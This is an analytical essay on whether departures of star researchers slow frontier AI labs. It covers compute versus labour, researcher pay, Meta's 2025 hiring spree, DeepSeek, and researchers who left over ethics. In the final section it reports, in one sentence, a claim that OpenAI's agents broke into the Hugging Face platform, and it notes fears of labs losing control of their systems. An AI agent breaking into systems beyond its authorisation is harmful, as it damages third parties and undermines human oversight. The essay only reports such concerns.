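Jones thinks superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously where nearly every task is cognitive, as in pure mathematics or software design, but perhaps only modestly where experiments are a large share of the work, as in particle physics. AI research happens entirely on computers, as software design does, but researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they run it on a very expensive machine, as physicists must with their accelerators. AI research therefore probably avoids the usual bottlenecks only in part.

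### What labs spend, and what spending shows

Epoch AI broke down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections for 2025, and they don't separate staff from other costs.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
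|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Minimax spent about three times as much on research and development compute as on staff, Z.ai about two and a half times, and Anthropic at least 1.4 times. Anthropic's ratio is probably higher, because its staff figure includes other costs. The staff figures also cover people who do no research.

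Compute can be this expensive without being the binding constraint. Suppose a lab spends $70 million on research compute and $30 million on researchers, and has split the money so that another dollar would do equal good in either place. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its proportional effect on output, so 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.7% and 1% more labour raises it by 0.3%. But 1% more compute costs $700,000 and 1% more labour costs $300,000, so the gain per dollar is the same and compute isn't binding in the sense used here.

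A lab still waiting for a data centre can't equalise its returns this way. It might be willing to pay double for chips today, but its accounts show only what it paid for the chips it has. In such cases, Cunningham and colleagues note, spending shares reflect the company's own beliefs about what its inputs are worth. Pay also depends on bargaining, so a high salary bill could mean that researchers are scarce or just that they negotiate well.

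A growing share of spending on compute also doesn't show that compute is getting scarcer. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes scarcer and more expensive takes up more of the budget, because the lab can't easily replace it. If σ is above 1, its share shrinks as the lab switches to other inputs. Budget shares therefore can't identify the binding constraint unless σ is already known.

### Progress in algorithms needs both

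On first reading, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) seems to suggest that a shortage of researchers holds a lab back more than a shortage of computing power. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, and outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power they took.

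Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less training compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute required for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If better ideas produce that drop, researchers might seem to be what a lab needs most.

But people find better algorithms by running experiments, which use chips. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab can use relatively little compute to train the final model and still use a great deal to find out how to train it. Researchers and compute produce algorithmic progress together, so its importance doesn't show which of them is in short supply.

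Some of the best ideas also show their full value only in large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. A lab that tested such an idea only on small models might discard it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this dependence on scale makes runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips less likely, but he thinks the effect is small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

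Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to high-end chips, but according to Epoch AI, it still trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,000 chips. Good engineering and good ideas evidently made up for a lot of missing hardware. The 2.8 million chip-hours cover only the final run, though, and not the experiments before it.

Much of the progress that seems to come from clever model design may also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of a lab's progress may therefore depend on people who collect and filter text, who aren't necessarily the famous researchers whose departures make the news. The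 tests were small and covered only pretraining, the first stage of training.

### What sped Anthropic up

Anthropic's recent acceleration is probably the best available test of what happens when a lab gets much more labour. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. If compute strictly limited progress, extra labour shouldn't have helped this much. The acceleration itself is uncertain, however. Lorica reports that the estimate falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models.

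Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out only training compute. Anthropic may also have given its researchers many more chips for experiments, and once AI had made them more productive, it had every reason to do so. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

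which is the σ = 1 case of the production function. If AI quadruples labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up 2.1 times. If the lab quadruples its research compute as well, progress speeds up 4 times, and compute deserves 45% of the credit. Counting it this way lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to less than half.

The objection is based on what a sensible company would have done rather than on a record of how Anthropic used its chips. But it is hard to believe that a lab would give its researchers several times as many experiments to run without giving them more chips. The objection also fits METR's failure to find a bottleneck, because a lab that can keep buying compute may never reach the limit that a fixed supply would impose.

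### When compute supplies the labour

Labour and compute are no longer separate inputs, because AI agents now do some of the research and they run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab now has to divide its chips between running the agents and running their experiments, so a shortage of chips is partly a shortage of labour too.

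If this process went far enough, progress could accelerate without any more people or training compute, and departures might hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close labs are to that point. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those points would have to roughly double research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI over a period in which its models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

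On these numbers, labs still depend on a growing supply of people and chips. The estimate is very rough, and it compares self-reported productivity with data on algorithms from 2024 or earlier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the human side more closely. AI can do some research tasks and not others, and the tasks need each other, with a σ of 0.61. However many agents the lab runs, the tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on research:

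highest possible research effort = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can perform. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited agents raise research effort to at most about six times what the researchers could achieve alone. If AI can do 80%, the maximum is about 62 times. In both cases the maximum research effort is proportional to the number of researchers, so losing a tenth of them reduces it by a tenth.

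This seems to support the third premise, but the ceiling matters only when a lab has agents to spare. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, and the more common obstacle was that AI remained too expensive to run, not that it could do too few tasks. Tadepalli also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which is the rival explanation.

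Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason why extra researchers may add little even when a lab has plenty of chips. Two teams that make the same discovery are worth no more than one, so a lab benefits from more researchers only if it can divide up the work. Experiments also take time, because one step often has to wait for another. Extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Trammell adds that AI systems that do research, unlike human researchers, will presumably not be tempted to leave and start competitors.

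### More researchers or better ones

All these limits concern how much research labour a lab has. Whitfill and Wu count every employee equally, from a lab's best scientist to its newest recruiter, so even a perfect estimate of σ would predict only the effect of adding or losing average employees.

Standard models of research are a poor guide to what a lab loses when an exceptional researcher leaves. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, considers that implausible.

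Research taste helps a lab learn more from each hour of chip time, so it acts more like extra compute than extra labour. If q is the amount learned per unit of compute, research effort becomes F(qK, L). Suppose agents have already raised a lab's labour to four units for every unit of compute, and the weights are equal as before. The table compares two ways to increase research effort.

| | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
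|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the labour again | +67% | +11% | 0 |
| Learning twice as much from each chip-hour | +27% | +67% | +100% |

If people and chips can't easily replace each other, this lab gains little from more researchers and a lot from choosing better experiments. If they can easily replace each other, more labour is still valuable, but AI agents can supply it, and a researcher who contributes only labour is easy to replace. Either way, the lab doesn't depend much on how many researchers it has, though it may depend on their judgement.

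The third premise is therefore too strong. Compute probably limits the frontier labs at least as much as researchers do, and the strongest evidence against this, Anthropic's acceleration, may owe a lot to extra chips. But top researchers still matter when compute is short, provided they choose better experiments than their replacements would. Those replacements could include AI, at least on problems that come with a score, like those in TasteVal.

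A researcher's good judgement also improves only the experiments she influences. Suppose a lab is limited by chips, and a researcher who directs 5% of its experiments leaves for a rival. If her successor learns half as much from each one, the lab loses 2.5% of what it would have learned, which it might not notice. But if she was responsible for choosing the design of the next flagship model, the same drop in judgement could waste months of work on the lab's largest cluster.

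## How much better the best-paid researchers are

The fourth premise is that a few researchers are much better than the rest. People who believe it usually point to pay. According to rough figures gathered by Epoch AI, a postdoc (a scientist on a short contract after a doctorate) earns around $50,000 a year, most researchers at a frontier lab earn about a million dollars, and a handful of stars earn more than $30 million. For comparison, the median pay of S&P chief executives was $17.1 million in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

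Pay figures for star researchers come from news reports and recruiters, and can differ widely. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a few people at each Chinese lab earn more than 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million), 10 to 20 people at each big company earn more than 10 million, and ordinary front-line researchers earn 2 to 3 million. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts top pay at 20 million yuan, which is still seven to ten times the first article's figure for ordinary researchers.

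Employers are also bidding for very few people. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that fewer than 1,000 people in the world were qualified to build the most advanced language models. One Chinese headhunter thinks that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run.

The best-paid researchers earn about 30 times as much as their close colleagues, but they may not be 30 times as good. Economists have known for decades why pay might not be proportional to ability.

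### Small differences, large salaries

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why top performers earn so much more than those just below them when, in a line quoted by the Minneapolis Fed, "most consumers would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between the two. He argued that under certain conditions a market turns small differences in ability into large differences in pay, which is now called the superstar effect.

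Small differences in skill can lead to large differences in pay only when one person's work can reach a huge market. A plumber who bills $200,000 a year and is 1% better than his rivals might charge $2,000 more. A researcher who makes a model 1% more valuable to customers who spend $20 billion a year on it adds $200 million. US wages fit this pattern. Epoch AI found that an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

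It also requires that quantity can't easily make up for quality. Adding a second mediocre singer to a concert doesn't make people enjoy it twice as much. If two decent singers were as good as one great one, nobody would pay much extra for the great one.

Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users and runs on a handful of models, so one person's improvement can reach all of those users. And because compute is scarce, labs can't make up for poor choices by running more experiments.

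### Ten experiments

Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them, and a top researcher gets insights from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because the lab can still run only ten experiments and would still get insights from about two.

Suppose the ten experiments cost $4 billion a year, close to Anthropic's reported spending on research compute in 2025. If the very good researcher chooses them, two produce insights, at $2 billion each. If the top researcher chooses them, three of her ten experiments produce insights. Three insights would cost $6 billion at the very good researcher's rate, so the top researcher's judgement saves the lab up to $2 billion a year. Even if she averaged only 2.1 insights, the saving would be $200 million.

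In a real lab, no single researcher chooses all the experiments. If the top researcher directs 5% of them, she controls $200 million of compute and gets as much from it as a very good colleague would get from $300 million. The lab could pay her nearly $100 million a year and still come out ahead.

But if she left and a very good researcher took over her share, the lab would lose only 2.4% of its insights. So a lab can rationally pay someone $100 million a year even if her leaving would barely slow it down.

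The $100 million is also an upper limit on her pay. It assumes that the lab would otherwise have run more experiments to get the extra insights, when the lab might have preferred to do without them. How much the lab has to pay depends on who else is bidding and how many researchers are as good as she is. Epoch AI notes that in the apple-picking model each additional researcher of the same quality adds less than the one before, so a lab with a dozen stars should offer less for the thirteenth.

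A lab would also struggle to tell which of the two researchers is better. If each runs ten experiments, and each experiment's success is a matter of chance at these rates, the very good researcher will do at least as well as the top one about 40% of the time. The lab would need roughly 300 results from each researcher to tell them apart reliably by the usual statistical standards. Each experiment costs $400 million, so the lab will never have that many results and has to rely on smaller tests, published papers and reputation.

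### Other reasons to pay so much

The best-paid researchers may be far better than their peers. Epoch AI mentions "yolo runs", in which a researcher relies on intuition to make many ambitious changes to a model at once, while most people would have to test each change separately. Advantages in different skills can also multiply. If research output is the product of five skills, someone who is 30% better at each will be 3.7 times as productive.

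Researchers also know trade secrets. According to 华尔街见闻, Chinese labs are really buying the "recipe" for a model, including its size, mix of data, training route and various tricks. A lab learns these by trial and error, and one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more. The article credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with quickly improving ByteDance's work on models that handle images and video as well as text. Some candidates reportedly reveal their team's methods in job interviews. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of applicants.

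Many top researchers are also managers, so part of their pay may be for running a team. Epoch AI uses Noam Brown as an example of a researcher whom two lesser ones couldn't replace, and he recently called himself a manager at OpenAI.

Pay may also reflect racing between firms. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that employers set their bids by what they would lose if a rival got the person. A lab that would gain $50 million from a researcher, and lose another $50 million if she joined a competitor, should bid up to $100 million for her, twice what her work is worth to the lab. On this account, pay depends on how much cash the bidders have and could collapse if they run short.

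Finally, employers may be wrong about how much researcher quality matters, or about which researchers are best. Some probably are, because it is hard to tell a top researcher from a very good one.

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, but they imply different losses for a lab when the researcher leaves.

| Why the pay is high | What one would expect to see | What the old lab loses |
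|---|---|---|
| The person is far better | Results stay far ahead for years, in new jobs and on new problems | A lot, for a long time |
| A small edge reaches a huge market | Results are slightly ahead, and pay rises with the lab's users and compute | A little research, worth a lot of money |
| Trade secrets | The benefit comes soon after the move and then fades | Its lead over the new employer, but not the knowledge itself |
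| Management | The old team gets worse, or follows its leader out | Whatever the next manager can't restore |
| Racing between firms | Pay falls when rivals drop out or run short of cash | Mainly what the rival gains |
| Misjudgement | The best-paid hires do no better than cheaper colleagues | Very little |

The best evidence would be a record of what the same researchers proposed before and after they changed labs, and how those proposals turned out. Epoch AI doesn't know of a good way to measure researcher quality. Tests such as METR's use small, isolated tasks, but a lab's projects involve millions of lines of code and a lot of coordination.

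### What Meta offered

The closest thing to an experiment began in mid-2025, when Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI labs by spending heavily. Its Llama 4 models had received a lukewarm reception that spring. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then tried to recruit researchers from rival labs.

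The offers were enormous by all accounts, but the exact figures are uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) reported that nobody was getting such a bonus, based on one researcher Meta had poached and a leaked recording of a company meeting. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report that Meta's Andrew Bosworth told employees $100 million was some new hires' total compensation.

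Fortune (2025) reported a higher figure, up to $300 million over four years, which Meta disputes. It also repeated a report of a $200 million package, spread over several years, for Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple. The best-supported claim is therefore that a few people received offers worth about $100 million in total. How many of them were paid that much, and over how many years, isn't public.

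### Who came and who left

Many people accepted Meta's offers. Gurman and Wagner (2025) report that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on one Friday in June: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that Meta hired up to ten people from OpenAI, more than from any other company.

Gizmodo reported that at least three researchers resigned from Meta within two months, two of whom returned to OpenAI after less than a month. A Meta spokesperson said it was normal for some people to decide to stay in their current job during intense recruiting. According to another report, at least eight people left the superintelligence team, including engineers and a senior product leader.

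Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid hires, stayed longer. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models in September 2026. His reasons are unknown.

The data firm People in AI found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785. Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% over the same period. People in AI works from LinkedIn profiles, so these numbers give only a rough comparison. Meta's figures also cover research scientists across the company, most of whom never received a nine-figure offer.

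Meta isn't the only lab with this problem. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati. He was back at OpenAI by January 2026 (The Next Web, 2026) and at Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

Pay is only part of why top researchers choose a lab. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineering director, told Fortune that the labs watch each other's compensation closely and end up paying about the same on average. Top researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what the lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public, or worry that AI will soon do their work and that this is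 their last chance to earn so much.

High pay can also attract the wrong people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried about newcomers who join for the money rather than the mission.

### Where Meta's models stood

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines a range of tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Meta's first Muse Spark model scored 43 in April 2026. By August its successor scored 54, which tied Meta for third among US labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported that Meta had reached the frontier. The new model scored 62, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 (66) and Claude Opus 5 (63).

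In October the firm rebuilt the index around harder tests, most of them private (Artificial Analysis (2026)), and Meta looked much worse on it. The same Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37 on the new scale (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*). Meta's next model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 in November (Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026)).

By then, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a score of 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above all three. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had scored 46 in October.

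The old tests had probably become too easy to separate good models from the best ones. Meta's models hadn't got worse in a few weeks, and the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) also jumped from 3 points to 12 when the index changed. Another version of Meta's new model, Muse Wonder Full, came first on one of the nine tests in October, but overall Meta was well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 17 months after the hiring spree began.

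### What the campaign proves

After Llama 4, Meta improved quickly but didn't reach first place, which fits most of the explanations in the table. The hires may be somewhat better than other researchers, or they may have brought recipes that helped Meta catch up but couldn't take it any further. Reaching first place would have been strong evidence that a few dozen people can transform a lab, while a failure to improve would have cast serious doubt on the fourth premise.

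There is also no way to observe how Meta would have done if it had kept its old staff. The company was reorganising its AI work and spending heavily on data centres at the same time, and either could account for much of the improvement. Turnover may also have wasted some of the talent. A brilliant researcher who stays for three weeks contributes almost nothing, and a team whose members keep changing may do worse than their abilities suggest.

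Another problem with judging star researchers by how well their employers do is that a lab in trouble has to pay extra to hire them, while a leading lab can pay less because people want to work there. Across the industry, the highest offers would then tend to come from labs that are behind, and expensive researchers would look useless even if they were excellent. Similarly, hospitals with the best doctors can have high death rates because they treat the sickest patients.

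OpenAI's experience counts at least mildly against the fourth premise. It lost more people to Meta than any other lab did, and it still had the second-best model in November 2026. Some of those people came back, though, and it could have hired others just as good.

### DeepSeek, a lab without stars

The Chinese lab DeepSeek seems to show that a lab doesn't need famous researchers. Its V3 model came close to the best American models at the end of 2024. Earlier that year, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that his team had no mysterious geniuses and was mostly recent graduates of top universities, doctoral students on internships, and people a few years into their careers.

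However, little-known researchers may still be unusually able. DeepSeek recruits from the same places as its richer competitors. 中国新闻周刊's *等不及毕业了！年薪600万抢人* (2026) reports that, of 14 people who graduated in 2026 from a leading language-processing lab at Tsinghua University, four went to ByteDance and one to DeepSeek. Liang may just be good at spotting able people before anyone else bids for them. In that case, DeepSeek is evidence that fame and pay are poor guides to ability, which supports the misjudgement explanation but doesn't show that ability is evenly spread.

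DeepSeek also had an advantage that the leaders lacked, since a lab that is catching up can read what others have published and skip ideas that failed. It has since fallen behind, and in November 2026 its V4.1 Flash scored 33 on the Intelligence Index, about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's score. A lack of star researchers may explain the gap, but export controls also keep DeepSeek short of chips. We can't tell from its position whether it lacks people or hardware, and we have the same problem in explaining Meta's gains.

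Meta's most expensive recruits and DeepSeek's young graduates both got close to the frontier, and neither group has stayed there. This makes it hard to believe that a few famous researchers are 30 times as good as their colleagues, although they could easily be two or three times as good, and a difference of that size would be very hard to detect from outside. The fourth premise is easiest to defend as a claim about money, because a small advantage in judgement, applied to billions of dollars of compute, can be worth a fortune to a lab.

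## Which departures were about ethics

The fifth premise is that enough top researchers will leave a lab, or refuse to join it, over ethics. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who quit and explained why. There have been at least ten reasonably clear cases since 2020, but most of those people worked on safety or policy, and only two worked on training models.

### Telling ethics apart from other reasons

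A resignation or dismissal counts as an ethical departure if a dispute over ethics was a main cause. It need not be the only cause, because few people leave a job for a single reason. The people who quit OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, for instance, disagreed with OpenAI about safety and also wanted to build a company.

Other kinds of disagreement can look ethical from outside. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, after arguing for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. His disagreement was strategic because he thought the industry was backing the wrong technology. It would have been ethical if he had left because he thought the technology was hurting people. A power struggle is about who gets to decide, whatever the decision is. A researcher who leaves because of exhaustion or better pay may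 also sincerely worry about safety.

A useful test of whether someone left over ethics is whether they would have stayed if the lab had stopped doing what they objected to. Someone who quits over a weapons contract would presumably have stayed if the lab had turned it down, so the risk of losing them gives the lab a reason to behave better. Someone who quits for twice the salary would have left anyway, so their departure gives the lab no such reason.

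Nobody can observe whether a researcher would have stayed if the ethical concern hadn't existed, so the available evidence is what people said when they left, documents, and what they gave up by leaving. Their statements aren't always reliable. Researchers who are joining a rival have a motive to call the old lab reckless, while those who still own shares in the old lab have a motive to give a harmless reason, such as wanting more time with their family. Giving up money makes a stated reason easier to believe, though it doesn't prove it.

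### Gebru, Hinton and Sutskever

Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 when she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the harms of large language models, including bias and energy use. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied that she would do so only if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said Google had fired her.

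Timnit Gebru's departure from Google counts as ethical under the definition because the dispute was about harm. Both sides agree that it began when Google asked her to withdraw a paper about the harms of a technology it was building. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and fell short of Google's standard for publication. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised its diversity efforts. The email alone would not have made her departure an ethical one, since it concerned how Google treated its employees. The definition covers both dismissals and resignations, so it doesn't matter who ended the job. Gebru later founded a research institute, DAIR.

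Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google in May 2023 is harder to classify. Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, had spent a decade at the company. He wrote on Twitter that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75, and he also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

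His motive was clearly ethical, but he had no dispute with Google. He thought the company was already behaving well, so better behavior could hardly have kept him there. His exit therefore doesn't meet the definition and gives the fifth premise little support, although The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names him among the insiders who raised the alarm before 2026.

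The same article names Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, whose departure is the hardest to classify. In November 2023 he and three other board members removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Within days Sutskever said he regretted it, and Altman returned. Sutskever resigned the following May. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and a month later he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

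Sutskever said in his farewell message that he was leaving OpenAI for a new venture, though the board fight suggests he left because he had lost a power struggle. In testimony made public in 2025, he described a memo in which he had accused Altman of repeatedly lying and setting executives against one another. A chief executive's honesty matters for safety, but the complaint was mainly about management. Safety may still have been a reason for his departure, since he was jointly running OpenAI's main team on long-term safety at the time, his co-leader resigned over safety the same week, and he then put the word "safe" in his new company's name.

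It is therefore unclear whether Sutskever left over ethics. Among the people who left, whether over ethics or not, only he had both a falling-out with a lab's leadership and a record of setting the direction of its most important models. If he did leave over ethics, he is an excellent example for the fifth premise, which otherwise has none of that stature.

### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He also refused to sign an exit agreement, which he believed would cost him most of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose that money makes his stated reason unusually credible, although OpenAI later let him keep his shares.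 OpenAI replied to him and other critics that it was proud of its record of providing safe and capable systems. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May. The team was meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people before anyone built them. According to Lawfare, a legal and security publication, OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. Leike wrote that his group had nevertheless been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

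Leike's case is probably the clearest ethical departure by a senior researcher. He named a specific failing that OpenAI could have corrected, and he went straight to Anthropic, a direct competitor, to lead similar work. The dispute arose partly from a shortage of chips, since product teams can't use the chips that a safety team is using.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team almost immediately after both its leaders left, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Lawfare concludes that the company had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, but a company might also break up a leaderless team for ordinary reasons. The broken compute pledge is stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the reorganisation.

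Fortune (2024) lists eight others who had left by August, all of whom had worked on AGI safety. By Kokotajlo's count, a group of about 30 had shrunk to about 16. One of the eight, the co-founder John Schulman, explicitly denied that he was leaving over ethics. He wrote that he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and do more hands-on work, not because OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. Most of the others gave little or no public explanation.

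In October Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy and led its AGI Readiness team, also left. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, but his main stated reasons were that he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI also disbanded his team. Brundage had not regularly dissented before. He was concerned when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 but later accepted it, and in 2023 he was among the first to sign the staff letter calling for Altman's return. His reasons for leaving are too mixed to confidently count his departure as one over ethics.

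The same week, former researcher Suchir Balaji accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law when it trained its models (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Balaji had helped collect the training data and had left in August because he thought the technology was doing more harm than good. OpenAI responded that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use law protected this. Balaji is one of the few people who left over ethics after working directly on making models more capable, and his objection was not about catastrophic risk.

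### Advertising, an adult mode and the Pentagon

The next cluster of departures came in February 2026. On the 9th, Mrinank Sharma posted a resignation letter from Anthropic, where he had led research on safeguards. He had studied chatbots that flatter their users and the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, among other subjects, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Resigns, Warning ‘The World Is in Peril’*. He wrote that organisations struggle to let their values govern their actions, and that people face pressure to set aside what matters most. He planned to study poetry, write and move back to Britain.

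Sharma's departure was ethical by his own account, though it is one of the weaker examples. He complained in his letter about how actions diverge from values, but he didn't name any Anthropic decision that he wanted reversed. He also wanted a different life. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned that week in a New York Times essay about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She worried that pressure to sell advertisements would eventually lead the company to manipulate people using what they had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, though she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI has said that advertisements don't affect the chatbot's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers.

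The newsletter Memorandum grouped these exits with two other events at OpenAI as a "safety brain drain". The company had disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, and dismissed a vice-president of product policy who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised, and she disputed the grounds it gave. When the two sides disagree like this and there are few public documents, outsiders cannot tell whether ethics was a main cause.

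A few weeks later, in March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over a military contract. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had then signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Kalinowski wrote on X that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had got. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

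Her exit clearly passes the test, since she objected to a particular decision soon after OpenAI made it. She was also a senior leader outside the safety teams. But she built robots and devices, and the argument that research taste is scarce applies mainly to people who choose which experiments to run on models.

### Benton and Coxon leave Anthropic

Until late summer 2026, departing staff had directed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. Then two people left Anthropic within a couple of weeks of each other.

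Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. Two weeks later, in a statement titled *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety, because they have too much to lose by falling behind. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Benton thought Anthropic had avoided a similarly severe incident partly by luck. He also objected that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He announced that he was joining METR, the evaluation group, to show that outsiders can check what labs are doing.

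Benton's complaint was about the whole industry. Anthropic could have addressed part of it by letting outsiders see more, but it couldn't have ended the competition by itself. Benton resembles Hinton in this respect, except that Benton thought his employer was part of the problem. He objected to how Anthropic and its rivals operate, so the definition covers him.

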